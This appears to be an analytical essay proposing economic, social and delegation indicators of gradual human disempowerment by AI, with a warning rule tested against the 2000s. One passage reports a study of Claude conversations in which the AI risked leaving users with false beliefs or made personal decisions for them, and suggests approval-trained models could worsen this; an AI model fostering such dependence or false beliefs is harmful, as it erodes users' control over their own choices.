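For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still create and how common and deep relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

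They don't say what level of each measure should cause alarm, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question. Some of their measures would also be hard to interpret. For example, laws that people can't understand may not be a sign of AI's influence, since the U.S. tax code was too complex for most Americans long before AI could draft one.

The next table covers eight indicators, some from their list and some that follow from the mechanisms described above. The timings are only judgements, because nobody has observed a decline like this from start to finish.

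| Indicator | How early it might move | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | Years before wages fall | An investment boom, or dearer chips |
| Entry-level hiring | Years before total employment falls | A general slump in hiring |
| Labour share | While pay is still rising | Weaker unions, or foreign competition |
| Households' share of spending | After the labour share, once other income no longer replaces lost pay | An investment boom |
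| Tax revenue from work | Together with the labour share | A cut in payroll taxes |
| Housing, energy and food prices against median income | Shortly before hardship | Building restrictions, or a war that raises oil prices |
| Couples, and the gap between wanted and actual children | Decades before the population shrinks much | People starting families later |
| Decisions and spending delegated to AI | Possibly before any economic measure | Sensible reliance on good advice |

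### The labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. A second measure, from the Commerce Department, divides employees' pay and benefits by all income in the country. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

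These readings fit poorly with Kulveit and colleagues' description of a labour share that has stayed near 60% for over a century. They used a different series, but *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the Bureau's was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it was still 63.9% in early 2000.

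Most of that fall happened before AI could do much office work, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing people. GDN Online attributed the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. Phillips also quotes a JPMorgan economist, Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital rose around the pandemic and has stayed high. That rise also came rather early for AI to be the cause.

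The speed of the recent fall is more unusual. The labour share fell a full percentage point in six months, to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, while the decline of the 2000s took well over a year per point. But quarterly figures are volatile, and this fall coincides with a surge in profits. Over the past year, profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% at corporations outside finance, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. Much of the fall in the labour share could reverse in the next recession.

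### AI's share of output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island. The island imports electricity and labour, trains AI models and sells AI services to everyone else. Its contribution to the economy is

AI GDP = model training + AI services − electricity − labour

For 2025, in billions of dollars, that comes to 110 + 164 − 12 − 11 = 251, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines. It is about 0.8% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. AI GDP grew by 145% that year, and at that rate it would pass 5% of output in 2028.

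Korinek and McKelvey also calculate that AI GDP, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,600% a year. They estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output fell by 94% a year, so each dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. The 2,600% growth rate is a poor guide to AI's importance because it values AI output at prices few buyers would have paid. In 2023 prices, AI GDP would have been $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

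The share in current dollars is more useful as a warning, though it may rise late because AI prices fall almost as fast as volumes grow and official statistics subtract most AI services as inputs to other products. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI starts to compete with human workers and not just with last year's AI. Its price could then stop falling, and its growth would show up in total output quite suddenly. If AI prices levelled off while use kept growing, that would therefore be an earlier sign than the share itself, although a chip shortage could also cause this.

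Much of the $251 billion is calculated rather than counted from actual sales. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies use half their compute for training and half for serving customers, and that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the compute. Their measure doesn't show who receives the income.

### Entry-level jobs

The clearest early sign comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles pay for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could take over and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

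Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

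Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Their chance of leaving or losing a job fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

There are good reasons not to attribute the full 19% to AI. Exposed occupations had already diverged from others before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In one comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. That gap halves to 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation. It falls to 8 points, and is no longer statistically significant, when they also account for interest rates and working from home. The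 adjustment for education may remove some of AI's own effect, though, if AI is good at exactly what people learn at university. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs.

These findings and those of SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* can both be true, although they seem to conflict. *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so they hardly affect an average for all ages. Unemployment statistics also classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never found a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If firms respond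 to AI by not hiring, unemployment by occupation will largely fail to show it. According to SIEPR, human resources executives do see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles.

SIEPR's doubts about timing are harder to answer. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and AI models could do little then. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the fall among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on. It probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody knows how much.

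American workers expect far more job losses from AI than have happened so far. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Job adverts and layoffs in exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to AI, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out displacement on anything like that scale. Fear is therefore a poor measure of current job losses, but it may help predict later ones, because the most worried workers tend to be those who use AI for core parts of their job, such as programming, and not just for drafting text.

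The payroll data will become more informative as today's young workers age. People who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 are now in their late twenties. At ages 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 5 points in one of the study's samples and 7 in the other, and only the 7-point gap is statistically significant. If those who missed a first job never catch up, the gap should widen and later appear among workers in their early thirties. Employers are probably just hiring people later if the gap closes.

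### Spending, taxes and the price of necessities

The labour share measures what people earn from work, but not whether they receive the income that machines generate. Consumer spending as a share of output helps to show whether they do. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 70% in the United States, a level that has been fairly stable. If the labour share fell while consumer spending's share held steady, households would be making up for lost pay through dividends, transfers or debt. If both fell, more of the money would be going somewhere other than households.

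A low household share of spending doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing people as customers. Chinese households account for only about 40% of their country's spending because so much of it goes into investment. A data-centre building boom could lower the American share in the same way for a few years. A high share can also be misleading, since a few very rich households could keep it at 70% while everyone else bought less.

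Tax revenue from work is one indicator of whether governments still need their citizens. Payroll taxes, which apply only to earnings from work, have provided about a third of US federal revenue in recent years. Income tax provides more, but it also covers investment income, so a stock market boom can raise receipts while pay stagnates. In the earlier example of a country that taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, a labour share of 52.7% means 69% of revenue comes from wages. If pay and productivity kept growing at last year's rates, that 69% would take about 27 years to fall to 50%.

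The change could also come much faster. Korinek and McKelvey warn that finance ministries will underestimate the chance of a sudden drop in revenue from work if they base ten-year forecasts on conventional statistics.

Prices are the most important indicator of absolute disempowerment. A useful measure would be the share of median household income needed to buy a fixed amount of housing, energy and food. The latest price data show no sign that people are being outbid for food or energy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter, or 2.5% excluding food and energy, so food and energy prices together rose more slowly than other prices. But this is only one quarter, and a national average can miss high electricity prices near a cluster of data centres.

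Housing costs are harder to interpret because strict building rules have made housing expensive in many cities for reasons unrelated to AI. Land prices may rise before rents do, since investors who expect AI companies to need land will buy it in advance. But those investors can be wrong, so a jump in land prices might reflect only their expectations.

### Couples, children and delegated decisions

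For family life, the most meaningful measure is the gap between the number of children people want and the number they have, which was about half a child for the American women described above. It takes around twenty years to measure because people have to finish having children first. The share of people in their late twenties who live with a partner would show a decline within a few years, although some of those who are single at 28 will have the family they want at 35. The two measures are most useful together, because if fewer people found partners and the gap later widened, the cause would be more worrying than a preference for small families.

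Delegated decisions are harder to count. *Who's in Charge?* comes closest for individuals, using AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, and for users who let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Two of its four authors are from Anthropic.

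Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to text someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait, and the users seem to have sent the messages unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages that AI had drafted, because the words didn't feel like their own.

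Among conversations that users rated, the share of moderate or severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may be real, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Customer satisfaction is therefore a bad test of whether people are keeping control of their own decisions. A company that trains its models to earn approval might unintentionally make the problem worse.

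Much of what the study counted may be harmless. Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, and handing over a decision can be reasonable, as when someone follows a good doctor's advice. The researchers found direct signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

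The study also can't show what companies and governments delegate. If a parcel company lets an AI system choose its suppliers, consumer conversations won't reveal it. Surveys of AI adoption are a poor substitute. SIEPR lists estimates that range from about 20% of firms to over 80% of employees, depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. Such surveys also don't distinguish a manager who polishes an email with AI from one who lets it spend the budget. There appear to be no official statistics on Kulveit and colleagues' two best measures, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the money it spends unsupervised.

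### A warning rule

Raising an alarm whenever any one indicator signals decline would produce frequent false alarms. If there were five indicators, and each independently gave a false alarm in one year out of five, at least one would be wrong in about two-thirds of years (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67).

Adding more indicators doesn't solve this by itself. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index of how exposed democracies are to AI, which combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 general ones. If each of the 117 indicators were wrong in one year out of twenty, about six would be wrong in a typical year. The paper does make a good case for watching small early triggers, because the damage may be hard to reverse by the time it is obvious.

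A more selective rule can follow the steps of the decline itself. Five things would count as warnings if they happened within the same two years:

1. The labour share falls by at least one percentage point, to a record low.
2. AI's share of output at least doubles.
3. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI falls at least 10% behind other jobs, among experienced workers as well as young ones.
4. Households' share of spending falls by at least two points.
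5. Housing, energy and food take up at least two points more of median income.

The alarm sounds if the first three happen together with either of the last two. The first three would suggest that machines are replacing people, and either of the last two would suggest that people aren't getting enough of the income from machines to make up for it. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops anyone from adjusting them later to get the answer they want.

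The 2000s are a good test of the rule, because the American labour share fell by roughly seven points in that decade without people becoming unnecessary. As written, the rule would pass too easily, since there was hardly any AI to measure, so a fairer test would replace AI with the computers and industrial robots of the time.

| Condition | 2000s, with computers and robots | Late 2026, with AI |
|---|---|---|
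| Labour share drops to a record low | Yes | Yes |
| Machines' share of output doubles | No | Yes |
| Exposed jobs fall behind at all ages | Yes | Only among young workers |
| Households' share of spending falls | No | Probably not |
| Necessities take more of median income | Yes | No clear sign |
| Alarm | No | No |

American factories lost about a third of their jobs in the 2000s, partly because of imports from China. House prices rose much faster than ordinary incomes until 2006, and oil prices did so until 2008. A rule that issued a warning whenever any three conditions held would therefore have given a false alarm.

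The stricter rule comes close to giving a warning, but doesn't because spending on computing didn't take up a rapidly growing share of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey point out that even while chips improved enormously, the semiconductor industry's share of output stayed modest and fairly stable, because each generation was so much cheaper than the last. AI's share is now growing fast, so this condition no longer protects against false warnings. Another wave of imports combined with a housing shortage could trigger the rule even if AI had little to do with it. Anyone using the rule would also have to check whether the missing jobs had moved abroad.

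The 2000s also show that one large shock can trigger several conditions at once, so the conditions aren't independent. If they were, and each gave a false alarm in one year out of five, the full rule would give a false alarm only about once in 350 years.

The rule can also give its warning too late or not at all. It is met only once households are already losing out, so a cautious government would want to act when the first three conditions held. Two hold now, and the third holds only for young workers. The rule would also miss a rich country that had handed all its important decisions to AI while its citizens lived well on dividends. Detecting that would require the missing figures on delegation.

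### Readings that would count against the decline

If the labour share had climbed back above 54% by the time AI's share of output passed 5%, it would be hard to argue that AI was making people economically unimportant. At recent growth rates, AI's share would pass 5% in about two years. A recovery in the hiring of young people would also be evidence against the decline, if it happened in jobs exposed to AI while AI kept spreading.

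SIEPR reports that job adverts for software developers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, grew faster over the past year than adverts for other occupations. However, the adverts don't show whether employers want beginners or people with ten years of experience. SIEPR also cites research in which firms that adopted AI employed 10% more people two years later. This result is weaker than it looks, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI.

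Other readings would be evidence against only part of this account. If the labour share kept falling but a typical household's spending grew as fast as the economy, people would be losing importance as workers without being priced out. They might still lose influence, since strikes would no longer work. If most people had the number of children they wanted, without first lowering their hopes, a shrinking population would be weak evidence that something had gone wrong.

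The most reassuring evidence that people still have influence would be organisations taking decisions back from AI. If hospitals, tax offices and parcel companies regularly ran for a week without their AI systems, with some delays and extra cost, people could still be in charge despite using AI heavily. If fewer of these organisations could do this each year, people would be losing control even if every economic indicator looked healthy.
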